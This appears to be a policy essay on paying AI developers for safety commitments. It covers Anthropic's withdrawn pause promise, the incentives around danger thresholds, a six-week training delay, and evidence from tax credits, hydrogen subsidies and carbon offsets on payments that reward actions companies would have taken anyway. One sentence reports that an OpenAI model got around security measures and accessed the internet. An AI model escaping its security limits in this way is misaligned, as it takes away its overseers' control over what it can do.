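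The promise to pause always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. That could easily happen, because several companies were only months apart.

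Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because they worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On closer study they became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open admission to a commitment the company would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, although Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

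Suppose a government had paid Anthropic every year since 2023 for its promise to pause. The company never had to pause during that time, so the government would have bought only the expectation that it would pause if required. An ordinary clawback for violations would have recovered nothing, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. To protect its money, the government would have needed a contract that also penalised withdrawal.

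Anthropic did keep a less expensive promise in the same policy. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It says the policy led it to develop these filters, and that some other companies then introduced similar ones. This is the company's own account, but plausible evidence that an unpaid promise can change behavior when the cost is moderate.

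### A reason not to find the danger

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued for the change because the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold. Once it did, it would have had to adopt very expensive protections or even pause. This argument matters for any reward linked to such a threshold.

The incentive is strong because the evidence is often unclear. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because knowing biology is different from being able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. An honest scientist could conclude that the risk is high or that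 it is low, but only a finding of high risk would be expensive for the company.

A payment can make this worse. Suppose a government pays a company $50m a year for promising to pause at a threshold, and a pause would cost the company $300m. If the company declares that its new model has reached the threshold, it must either pause and lose $300m or carry on and repay the $50m. If it decides that the evidence is inconclusive, it keeps the $50m and sells the model. The larger the payment, the more the company loses by declaring that the model has reached the threshold and carrying on. This can affect the result without anyone lying, because managers can ask for one more test or set a higher standard of proof.

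Anthropic says that when its own results were unclear, it added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. It also says that it could do this at reasonable cost, but may not be able to at higher levels of danger. The case therefore doesn't show how a company would behave if caution meant giving up a product.

A company that sets its own thresholds can change them. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic promised to explain in detail, if a model reached that threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The new policy recommends that the industry produce a similar explanation at the higher threshold, but Anthropic no longer promises to write one. A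 government that had paid for the original promise would now be getting less for its money, unless its contract held Anthropic to the original definitions.

### A delay that nobody paid for

Anthropic began its six-week pretraining delay nine months after giving up its promise to pause. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no incident had prompted it. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security measures and accessed the internet.

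These delays show that companies sometimes make real sacrifices without a reward, and that written promises don't reliably predict when they will. How much Anthropic gave up is still uncertain. Two readers of StanislavKrym's post discussed this without inside information. One asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now have spent its time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. The other replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

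The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also estimates that the six-week delay will slow AI by much less than six weeks. It expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay's length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate comes from the group's own computer model of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced an earlier version, describes it as a forecast of when AI will reach milestones such as automating all coding or greatly outperforming the best humans at almost every mental task. A central part of the forecast is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model, each a number the forecasters must estimate. One concerns "research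 taste", the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be useful. The forecasters then compare when the milestones arrive with and without a delay. Because the inputs are uncertain, the model gives a range of answers, and two to three days is the middle of that range.

The six-week postponement causes a delay of only a few days, mainly because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on existing models and use what they learn in the run that starts in January. Lifland contrasts this with Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve its successors. If Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock, using the same group's model, found that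 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The shorter wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself.

The figure of two to three days is less precise than it looks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. While building a variant of the model in *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) found that the forecasts also depend heavily on a few assumptions. If AI gets better much more slowly at judging which results will be valuable in the real world, the date at which it surpasses top experts moves from June 2027 to February 2029, so the model is too sensitive to measure a delay to the day. But the broader finding, that the delay postponed danger by much less than six weeks, depends only on the assumption that research continued at close to its normal pace.

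The estimate also leaves out much of what Anthropic wanted from the delay, which Amodei said was mainly time to improve security and alignment. If the company used those weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the delay could have been worthwhile even if it didn't slow AI progress. A government would have to decide which of these benefits it was paying for. If it had paid $100m to slow AI down, each day by which AI progress was postponed would have cost about $40m, even if Anthropic would not have delayed without the money. If it wanted better security, it could have paid for the security work directly.

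### What the law already requires

Some safety measures that used to be voluntary are now required by law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules require developers of the most capable models to write frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the two state laws require them to publish these. The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m. These companies must also follow their frameworks, although each still decides most of what its framework contains.

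The law therefore now requires the companies it covers to have a framework, which was a condition of the credit that Haykel proposed in 2025. Companies appear to be responding to the law. The Future of Life Institute says that five of them published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If a credit had been introduced at the same time, people could easily have attributed the improvement to it.

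The law also overlaps with some newer promises. SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's voluntary risk reports looks broadly consistent with what the law already requires. Anthropic publishes a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. A government that wanted to reward Anthropic's voluntary policy would have to compare it with the framework and pay only for what the framework leaves out, such as the public list of safety goals.

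An American reward would have little effect on most of the companies that have not published a safety framework. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none when the Future of Life Institute graded them, and a tax credit is worth little to a company that pays little or no American tax. Smaller American developers are better candidates for a reward, because many have never written a framework and the main duties in SB 53 don't apply to them. But they are less likely to build the models that most worry governments.

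The legal baseline could also fall. Lotz reports a continuing debate in Washington over whether federal law should override state AI rules. If Congress removed the requirement to publish, a reward for publishing would once again pay for something voluntary. Even then, the reward would probably change little at the largest American developers, which had frameworks before any American law required them.

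## How much of a tax credit goes to companies that would have acted anyway?

In most of the tax credits and rebates that economists have studied closely, at least half the recipients would have acted without the money, and shares of about three-quarters are common. No AI safety credit exists to measure, but the older programmes give a rough idea of what to expect. They also show how hard it is to write a rule that excludes spending a company had already planned.

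### Measuring the share

Nobody can observe the same household or company both with and without a subsidy, so economists compare similar ones that were offered different amounts. *Free Riders and the High Cost of Energy-Efficiency Subsidies* (Boomhower and Davis, 2013) does this using a national programme in Mexico that helped 1.5 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. The grants were about $30, $110 or $170, with larger grants for households that had used less electricity. Households just below a cut-off were almost identical to those just above it but qualified for more money, so any jump in participation at the cut-off was almost certainly due to the larger grant. Households had little chance to manipulate the size of their grant, because it depended on past bills and a complicated formula.

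When the grant for an air conditioner rose from $110 to $170, participation rose by only 21%, so 83% of those who received the larger grant would have taken part for the smaller one. Each extra participant therefore cost about $460, which covers their own $170 grant and an extra $60 for each of roughly five other households that would have accepted $110. At the four cut-offs that Boomhower and Davis analysed, between 70% and 84% of participants would have accepted the lower grant.

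Those figures compare a larger grant with a smaller one. Boomhower and Davis had to extrapolate to estimate what would have happened with no grant at all. Their 2013 draft put the share who would have replaced their appliances anyway at 31%. The published version, *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs* (2014), put it at about half. The revision was large even though the study had billing records from more than 25 million households.

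The 2009 stimulus law gave American states $300m for rebates on efficient appliances, and each state chose its own dates and amounts. In *Consumers' Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, Houde and Aldy (2017) compared changes in a large retailer's sales in states where a rebate was available with changes elsewhere. They found that about 70% of people who claimed a rebate would have bought an efficient appliance in the same period anyway, and another 15–20% had only shifted their purchase by a few weeks. When they included the three months before and after each rebate period, the effect on sales disappeared.

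An AI company could shift its spending in the same way. If it expected a credit to start in January, it could postpone a November security test until then and claim the credit, without doing any more testing over the two years than it had planned.

The best recent estimate for electric cars comes from a model of the whole market. American buyers could get a credit of up to $7,500, but the rules on which cars qualified changed several times. Cars assembled outside North America lost the credit in August 2022, then became eligible again in January 2023 if the customer leased them, and leasing of those cars rose sharply. In *The Effects of "Buy American"*, Allcott, Kane and colleagues (2026) used such changes and data on buyers' second choices to set up their model, then ran it without the credits. They estimate that 72–84% of recipients would have chosen an electric car anyway, and that the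 government spent between $26,500 and $36,500 for each additional electric car. Their model leaves out slower effects, such as manufacturers designing new cars because of the credit.

*Economic Perspectives on Electric Vehicle Tax Credits* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that other studies of electric car credits mostly put the share near seven in ten. When Germany abruptly ended a $4,900 subsidy, sales fell by 26.6% from the year before, which fits a share of about three-quarters. Buyers often credit the subsidy with more influence. *The US Federal Tax Incentive Encourages Buyers to Lease and Purchase* (Hoogland, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 6,200 Californians with plug-in cars, and many said they would not have chosen one without the credit. Their answers are weaker evidence than what German buyers actually did, because the question was hypothetical and the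 people answering had benefited from the credit.

The evidence on companies is hardly more encouraging than the evidence on households, even though companies have accountants to work out what a credit is worth. *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik 2018) reviews 30 studies of the tax breaks and grants that American states and cities offer firms to move there, expand or stay. Typical incentives changed the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that received them. At least 75% would have decided much the same without the money. Bartik thinks many of the studies overstate the effect, so the true share may be higher.

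Wind and solar developers seem to respond more. Bistline and Watten (2024), in *Inframarginal Investments with Clean Energy Subsidies*, could not isolate the effect of the tax credits, so they studied how developers responded to changes in local electricity prices between 2010 and 2019. They assumed that developers respond to a dollar of subsidy as they do to a dollar of market revenue. On that assumption, in states with no binding requirement for renewable power, about a third of new wind capacity and half of new solar would have been built without the credits. In states with a binding requirement, theory predicts that all of it would have been built anyway, and their data were consistent with this.

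### Why the shares differ

The size of the reward relative to the cost of the action matters. The American appliance rebates covered 12–15% of the price and had almost no lasting effect. The Mexican grants averaged $149 for appliances that cost just over $400, and about half the participants would not have acted without them. The two programmes differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

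A low share of participants who would have acted anyway (the inframarginal share) is a poor target in itself, because a government can usually lower it by paying everyone more. In their 2013 draft, Boomhower and Davis estimated that capping the Mexican grant at $30 would raise this share from 31% to 69%, yet make the programme more cost-effective. Each extra replacement would cost about $97 with the cap ($30 ÷ 0.31) and about $216 without it ($149 ÷ 0.69), where the divisor is the share of participants who would not have acted otherwise.

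Of the other motives, a legal duty is the strongest. Bistline and Watten's result for states with binding requirements would apply equally to a credit for publishing a safety framework that the law already requires. Commercial motives have a similar effect. A laboratory needs to stop its chatbot from insulting customers with or without a credit, but it has much less reason to pay for research that mainly helps its rivals.

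A credit can also fail because supply is limited. In 2006 and 2007, American tax credits for the Toyota Prius had little or no effect on total sales because buyers were already on long waiting lists. Experienced safety researchers may be similarly scarce. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that wages make up about 70% of the spending that qualifies for the general research credit, so companies may use part of the credit to pay researchers more for the same work. A safety credit could have this effect for several years, until universities and companies train more people.

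A tax credit can be worthwhile even if a large share of it goes to companies that would have acted anyway. Bistline and Watten estimate that the clean electricity credits in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act cost about $96 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, including those payments. That is less than most recent estimates of the damage a tonne does, which range from $100 to $360. A safety credit could likewise be worth paying if the additional work prevented enough harm, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much harm a dollar of safety research prevents.

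### How a base excludes old spending

An incremental credit is meant to reduce waste by paying only for spending above a base. Suppose a laboratory would spend $40m on safety research without a credit and $50m with one. A flat credit of 25% pays $12.5m for $10m of new research. An incremental credit of 25% on spending above $40m pays $2.5m, a fifth as much, and the incentive is the same because the laboratory still gets 25 cents for each extra dollar it spends.

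A tax credit for spending above a base amount works perfectly only if the base equals what the company would have spent anyway. Tax authorities estimate that figure from past spending, so a company that knows the formula knows that spending more this year will raise its base later, which can reduce its future credits.

The alternative simplified credit, one of two main versions of the American research credit, shows the effect. The Treasury Department gives the formula:

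credit = 14% × (this year's spending − half the average of the previous three years)

An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents of credit this year. It also raises the three-year average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, and so raises the base by a sixth. The company loses about 2.3 cents of credit in each of those years, or 7 cents in total. Its net gain is 7 cents, or about 8 cents if the later losses are discounted. The Congressional Research Service also gives a figure of 8 cents.

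The base does not save the government money compared with a flat credit that gives the same incentive. A company that spends a steady $100m a year on research has a base of $50m and receives $7m without changing what it does. A flat 7% credit would also pay it $7m, and would give it the same 7 cents for an extra dollar of research. The Congressional Research Service therefore concludes that the American credit targets new research no better than a flat credit on all research. It estimates that the credit raises research spending by between 8.6% and 34.3%, depending on how strongly companies respond to lower costs. If that is right, between 74% and 92% of the research that companies do with the credit would have happened without it.

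Congress had already tried a stricter base. The original credit of 1981 paid 25% of research spending above the full average of the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending earned 25 cents immediately but raised the base, which reduced the credit by about 8.3 cents in each of the next three years. A growing company therefore gained little more than early use of the money. In 1989 Congress replaced the moving average with a fixed base, set by the share of revenue each company spent on research between 1984 and 1988. Spending more no longer raised a company's future base, but the base gradually became a poor measure of what companies would have spent without the credit. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in 2009 that a substantial part of the credit was a windfall and that the outdated base was an important cause.

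A recent base therefore discourages growth in spending, while an old one becomes a worse estimate each year of what the company would have spent without the credit. The choice is harder than usual for AI companies because a company may have been a tenth of its current size three years ago.

### The proposed safety credit

Haykel argues that the credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would reward new investment, because a developer must spend more than it did the year before to qualify. But last year's spending doesn't affect the size of the credit in Haykel's example, where an imaginary developer called Matrix spends $40m on qualifying research and receives 25% of the whole amount, or $10m.

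If Matrix spent $39m last year, spending $1m more this year earns it a $10m credit. A credit on the increase alone would pay $250,000. If Matrix spent exactly $40m last year, spending $40m again earns it nothing, but one more dollar of research would earn it the full $10m, so any competent finance department would make sure the company spent that extra dollar.

The credit would be worth less if the $10m were, in Haykel's words, only "the tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, the exemption would save Matrix $2.1m, which is about 5% of its safety spending but still more than twice the $1m increase.

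The rule excludes very little when budgets are growing fast. Suppose a laboratory's total research budget rises from $1bn to $3bn in a year while its safety budget rises from $40m to $60m. The laboratory qualifies for a $15m credit even though safety has fallen from 4% of its research budget to 2%.

A better formula would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose a laboratory spends $10m, $20m and $40m on safety in three successive years and $80m in the fourth, all as planned. The simplified research credit would set a base of about $11.7m in the fourth year, which excludes only 15% of that year's spending. A credit on the increase over the previous year would exclude half, but would still apply to $40m of planned growth. Setting the base as a share of total research spending would handle growth better, but the share would have to differ between companies, because a laboratory that trains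 very large models may spend a smaller share on safety than a small one that works mostly on safety.

The proposed rule also favours small, steady increases in spending over one large project. The table compares three developers that had each been spending $40m a year. The second raises its spending by $2m every year. The third pays for a large project in the first year and then winds it down.

| Safety spending in years 1, 2 and 3 | Total above $40m a year | Proposed safety credit | 25% of the increase over the previous year | US simplified research credit |
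|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m, $40m, $40m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $8.4m |
| $42m, $44m, $46m | $12m | $33m | $1.5m | $9.9m |
| $100m, $50m, $40m | $70m | $25m | $15m | $15.2m |

Under the proposal, the second developer receives $33m for $12m of extra research. The third does almost six times as much extra research and receives less, because its spending falls after the first year. A developer that wanted to build an expensive secure testing facility would receive more by spreading the cost over several years, even if it needed the facility now. The simplified research credit pays the third developer more than the second, but it also pays $8.4m to the developer that changed nothing.

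A company might claim two credits for the same work. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the safety credit as a complement to existing research incentives, and technical safety research could often qualify for the general research credit too. Part of the work is therefore already subsidised, so any estimate of what the new credit adds should use spending under the existing incentives as its baseline. All these calculations also assume that the reported spending is on genuine safety research, but a company could inflate the figure by relabelling other work.

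### Additionality written into a rule

The United States has tried to write additionality into its tax credit for clean hydrogen. The Inflation Reduction Act created the credit, Section 45V of the tax code, which pays producers according to the greenhouse gases released in making each kilogram of hydrogen. The IRS's *Credit for Production of Clean Hydrogen and Energy Credit* (2025) lists the rates before adjustment for inflation. A plant that meets certain wage and training rules earns $3 per kilogram of hydrogen if making that kilogram releases less than 0.45kg of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and $0.60 if it releases between 2.5kg and 4kg. Above 4kg, the plant earns nothing.

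Producers can make hydrogen by using electricity to split water, but it is hard to decide where the electricity came from. A hydrogen plant might buy the output of an old wind farm and call its product clean. But the wind farm was already supplying homes and factories, and gas or coal plants may have to generate more power to replace it. Making a kilogram of hydrogen this way takes roughly 50 kilowatt-hours. If gas plants supply the extra power and emit 0.4kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, each kilogram of hydrogen causes about 20kg of emissions, five times the legal limit.

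The law requires producers to calculate emissions with GREET, a computer model from Argonne National Laboratory that adds up emissions through to the point of production. The result depends heavily on which power plants the calculation includes. The Treasury therefore proposed three tests in December 2023. A producer that wants to count its electricity as clean must meet all three:

- The electricity must come from new clean supply (incrementality).
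- The clean plant must generate it in the same hour as the hydrogen plant uses it (hourly matching). Otherwise a producer could buy solar power at noon and run on gas at night.
- The clean plant must be in the same region, or able to deliver power there (deliverability).

Many hydrogen companies opposed the tests, according to Pillsbury's *Treasury and IRS Issue Final Regulations*. Their main objection was that strict rules would stifle a young industry by making hydrogen too expensive before producers had learned to lower its cost. A plant that can run only when new wind or solar farms are generating stands idle for much of the day, so its owners must recover the cost of the equipment from fewer kilograms of hydrogen. The objection has some force, since a credit that nobody can afford to earn produces no additional hydrogen, but subsidizing hydrogen whose production raises emissions would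 defeat the credit's purpose.

After receiving more than 30,000 comments (Shaw, *Final Regs Expand Sec. 45V Credit to More Hydrogen Production Sources*), the Treasury relaxed the rules in January 2025. It postponed hourly matching from 2028 to 2030. Until then, producers only have to match their electricity over a whole year. Plants that open before 2030 will still have to switch to hourly matching (JD Supra, *Final Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production Tax Credit Regulations Issued*). The final rules kept the regional test but allowed some transfers between regions (JD Supra, *Final Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production Tax Credit Regulations*).

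The Treasury also widened the definition of new supply to include some power from nuclear plants at risk of closing, power from plants that have added carbon capture, and power generated in California and Washington (Jones Day, *Final Regulations Issued in Final Days of Congress*, 2025). Each addition depends on a judgement about what would otherwise happen. If a reactor would have closed, keeping it open adds clean power just as a new wind farm would. California and Washington limit their total emissions and require clean electricity, so extra demand there should lead to extra clean supply. A reactor's owner has a reason to exaggerate the risk of closure, and the rules limit the exception to 200 megawatt-hours per reactor for each hour it operates (Cleary Gottlieb, *Clean Hydrogen Regulations Finalized*).

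Congress then shortened the programme in its July 2025 budget law, which moved the deadline to begin building a plant from the end of 2032 to the end of 2027. Plants that qualify can still claim the credit for ten years, but far fewer are likely to be built, so the rules may never be tested on the scale their drafters expected.

An AI safety credit could use tests like those for hydrogen, which rely on dates, meter readings and locations that an inspector can check without guessing at anyone's motives. It could pay only for staff hired after the credit began, or only for tests of a model that the company is selling at the time. But new supply is not always additional. A new wind farm passes the first hydrogen test even if its developer would have built it anyway, and Bistline and Watten's estimates suggest that this is true of about a third of new wind capacity, even where no law requires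 it. Likewise, a fast-growing AI company hires new safety researchers every year, so a credit for new staff would pay for some it would have hired without the credit.

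## Can officials judge what a company would have done without the payment?

Officials can examine each applicant's plans and decide whether it would have done the same without the payment, instead of using fixed tests like those for hydrogen. Carbon offset programmes have tried this thousands of times, and most of the evidence suggests they approved far too many projects.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol created the largest of these programmes, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A wind farm in India, for example, could earn credits and sell them to a company in a rich country, which could then emit more. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CDM's ten-member board received 7,808 applications between September 2004 and December 2013. The board had to decide on about five applications every working day, and it approved more than 95% of them.

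### The four tests

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) set out the tests in order. A project that was the first of its kind in its area could skip them. Every other applicant began by listing the realistic alternatives to the project and removing any that were illegal. If only the project itself was left, the law already required it, so it was not additional. This is the easiest test to check because laws are public. But the applicant drew up the list, and could keep an illegal alternative on it by showing that the authorities widely failed to enforce the law.

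The applicant then usually had to show that the project would be a poor investment without credits, by comparing its rate of return with a benchmark, which was 8% for almost all Chinese wind farms. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan et al., 2016) found that most of these wind farms reported a return of 6–7% without credits and 8–10% with them. Very few reported a return just below 8% with credits, while a large number reported one just above it.

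That pattern could have an innocent explanation, since developers may have applied only when credits would make their project worthwhile. But about 70 of the Chinese wind farms reached 8% only by assuming credit prices as high as €17, when €10 was typical. More than half of the Vietnamese hydropower projects would also have missed their benchmarks at €10. Applicants also supplied most of the other figures, including construction costs and expected output, and small changes to several of them could turn a good investment into a bad one. In the 30 applications that Cames and colleagues sampled, no applicant tested what would happen if two assumptions were wrong at once. Some developers admitted to using one calculation for the CDM and another for their lenders, and the CDM did not require applicants to declare that their figures were true.

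Applicants could avoid the profit test by showing that a barrier, such as a lack of trained staff, blocked the project and that credits would overcome it. This was easy to argue because every investment faces some barriers. About 24% of the projects registered before 2010 relied on barriers without calculating a return. In late 2009 the board told applicants to put a price on any barrier that money could remove. The share then fell to 1–2%, mostly because applicants went back to the profit test.

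Finally, the applicant had to show that similar projects were not already common. Under rules introduced in 2011, a technology counted as common practice if more than three comparable plants used it and they made up more than 20% of all comparable plants. Cames and colleagues consider this test more objective in principle, because officials can use statistics for a whole industry. In practice, applicants had a lot of influence over which plants counted as comparable. In a sample of 30 projects, 24 compared themselves only with plants in their own province or region. The rules also ignored other CDM projects, so if every new wind farm applied for credits, wind power could never count as common practice, even if it supplied half the market.

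Outside firms were supposed to check these claims before an application reached the board. In nine of the 30 cases, their reports simply repeated what the applicant had written about common practice.

### How many of the credits were real?

Cames and colleagues assessed each type of project and concluded that 85% of projects, which accounted for 73% of the credits available between 2013 and 2020, probably either were not additional or overstated their savings. They had high confidence in only 2% of projects and 7% of credits.

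These are judgements about types of project, not measurements of what each developer would have done, but the reasoning behind them is useful. Selling credits typically added two or three percentage points to a wind farm's return. A change in the electricity price or the cost of turbines could easily affect the return as much, so an official had little chance of telling whether the wind farm would have been built without credits. A factory that destroys a waste gas, however, earns almost nothing from doing so except credits, so without them it probably would not destroy the gas unless a law required it to.

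Calel and colleagues tested whether individual projects would have been built without credits, and did so without relying on anyone's claims. Among 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits, they looked for registered ones that were at least as large, as windy and as close to the electricity grid as an unsubsidised one built in the same state and year. If a developer was willing to build the worse wind farm without credits, someone would almost certainly have built the better one without them too. In 2011, for example, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi with CDM support. Ten miles away, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt wind farm that year without it, on a less windy site farther from the grid.

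By this standard, 257 of the 476 registered wind farms would very probably have gone ahead anyway, and they received 52% of the credits. The true share could be higher, because the method detects a wasteful subsidy only where a worse unsubsidised project exists nearby. The officials also did worse than chance, since in more than 99% of simulations, a lottery among wind farms built in the same state and year gave fewer credits than the CDM did to projects that would very probably have gone ahead anyway.

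The main weakness of the method is that a registered wind farm might have had a hidden cost, such as a difficult site, that credits helped to cover. When Calel and colleagues compared only wind farms in the same village and year, they could identify far fewer wasted subsidies (13% of registered wind farms), though the lottery still usually did better than officials. The lottery lost its advantage when they assumed that registered wind farms were over 20% less windy and over 20% farther from the grid than the data indicated. It also lost its advantage when they assumed that each developer would have built a smaller wind farm without credits, and counted only that smaller part as wasted. The finding that many credits were wasted is therefore stronger than the finding that officials did worse than chance.

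They also extrapolate from Indian wind power to the whole CDM and estimate that the program allowed 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. This estimate is much less certain, because factories that destroy waste gases were probably more often additional than wind farms.

Probst and colleagues (2024) made the broadest estimate, combining studies that covered nearly a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. They estimated that fewer than 16% of these credits represented real reductions, according to *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of the evidence. At that rate, a buyer who pays $5 for a credit pays more than $31 for each tonne actually avoided. The 16% figure may not hold for other credits, since researchers have often studied the projects they found most suspicious.

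### Forests and their comparison areas

Many offset projects protect forests. In one type, REDD+, the developer predicts how much forest would disappear without the project, often by extending past trends. This baseline usually stays fixed for ten years.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) checked such predictions in six countries. It compared each project with a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of other areas that together had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. If the synthetic control then loses 1,000 hectares and the project area loses 700, the project has probably saved 300 hectares. But a developer that had predicted a loss of 5,000 can claim to have saved 4,300.

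Only eight of 26 carbon offset sites showed evidence of reduced deforestation, according to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*. The 18 projects with enough public data were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only about 5.4 million (6.1%) would have been real. Projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation accounted for 68% of the credits, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023).

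Verra, which certified the projects, disagreed in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). It argues that nobody can observe what would have happened without the projects, so a synthetic control is not automatically better than a developer's baseline, which draws on local knowledge. Developers also choose forests that are under threat, whereas the comparison areas may not have been.

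Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made more specific criticisms. Several of them work for a forest-mapping company, and one sat on a Verra advisory group, but their objections can be checked. One project was in dense Congolese rainforest and was meant to stop logging under an existing concession, but three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna and none had a logging concession. A Colombian project lost 7,000 hectares less than its synthetic control, but 2,500 hectares more than the control when Mitchard and colleagues removed a single filter from the method.

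They also objected to the satellite map. West and colleagues had used the same map for the projects and the comparison areas, which might seem to cancel out its errors. In fact, the errors shrink the difference between the two:

measured saving = true saving × (share of cleared forest detected − share of intact forest wrongly marked as cleared)

In drier parts of Africa, one study found that the map detected only 19% of clearing and wrongly marked 8% of intact forest as cleared. A project that saved 1,000 hectares there would therefore appear to have saved 110. In wet tropical forest, the error rates published by the map's creators imply that the same project would appear to have saved about 830.

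These criticisms make 6.1% unreliable as an exact figure, but they don't show that most of the credits were real. Correcting two calculation errors that Mitchard and colleagues found would raise the figure only to 9.8%. Better maps and comparison areas might raise it further, especially in Africa. Mitchard and colleagues suggest comparing small patches of similar forest instead. A study that did this for 40 projects found 47% less deforestation inside them than outside. West and colleagues reply that even reductions of this size are much smaller than the projects claimed. A project can halve deforestation and still sell several times too many credits if its baseline is high enough.

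*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later studied 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% had met their reported emissions targets, according to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre. The study also used synthetic controls, so it supports the earlier result but does not settle the dispute about that method.

### Why the judgements went wrong

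Private information is the most obvious cause. The developer knows what its lenders have agreed to and which costs it has padded, but the official sees only a spreadsheet. India's national authority hardly tried to get the missing information. One of its officials said that it took the "project developer at his word", according to a leaked American diplomatic cable that Calel and colleagues quote.

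Adverse selection can do as much damage even when nobody lies. India's authority wanted projects that would help the country develop, so it favored large wind farms in good locations, which needed credits least. Calel and colleagues found 124 wind farms whose developers applied to the CDM, failed, and built them anyway. By their test, 43% of these were clearly good enough to build without credits, compared with 54% of the wind farms whose applications succeeded. The mix of projects also changed over time. In 2007, projects with no income except credits made up about two-thirds of the CDM's portfolio. Cames and colleagues estimated that such projects would supply less than a quarter of the credits available between 2013 and 2020.

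West and colleagues suggest that baselines were inflated because some developers forecast badly, some had fixed baselines that they could not adjust when conditions changed, and some exaggerated on purpose. In Brazil, government action sharply reduced deforestation between 2004 and 2012. Forest projects whose baselines used the earlier, higher rates could therefore claim credit for reductions the government had achieved.

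A payment can also create the problem it is meant to solve. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that strongly warms the climate. The CDM paid factories to destroy it. Destroying the gas was cheap and almost certainly additional where no law required it, but the credits became worth much more than the refrigerant. Calel and colleagues recount that Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to produce more waste gas so that they could be paid to destroy it. An official who asked only whether a factory would have destroyed the gas without payment would have correctly answered no and still approved a harmful deal.

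The CDM later tightened the benchmark that limited how many credits a factory could earn, and regulators banned buyers from using the problematic credits to meet their legal obligations. Cames and colleagues rate HFC-23 projects under the revised rules among the few in which they have high confidence. They still recommend excluding these projects from the CDM, because governments could achieve such cheap reductions through ordinary regulation.

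Leakage is harder to see in an application. If one owner stops logging, the price of timber may rise and encourage another owner to log more. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* explains that the usual tests look at each project separately and tend to miss such effects. It cites earlier research that found most CDM projects did not account for leakage through markets and prices. Credits can also attract production, because a chemical plant that earns them for cutting its emissions can undercut one that doesn't. Some of the reduction may then come from output that moved from other plants.

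A real reduction can also be reversed later, for example when a protected forest burns. Forest programmes therefore hold some of each project's credits in a shared reserve, called a buffer pool, and cancel credits from it after a loss. California designed its pool to cover losses for 100 years. In *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022), Badgley and colleagues found that in less than a decade, wildfires had used up at least 95% of the part set aside for fire.

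### Attempts to repair the tests

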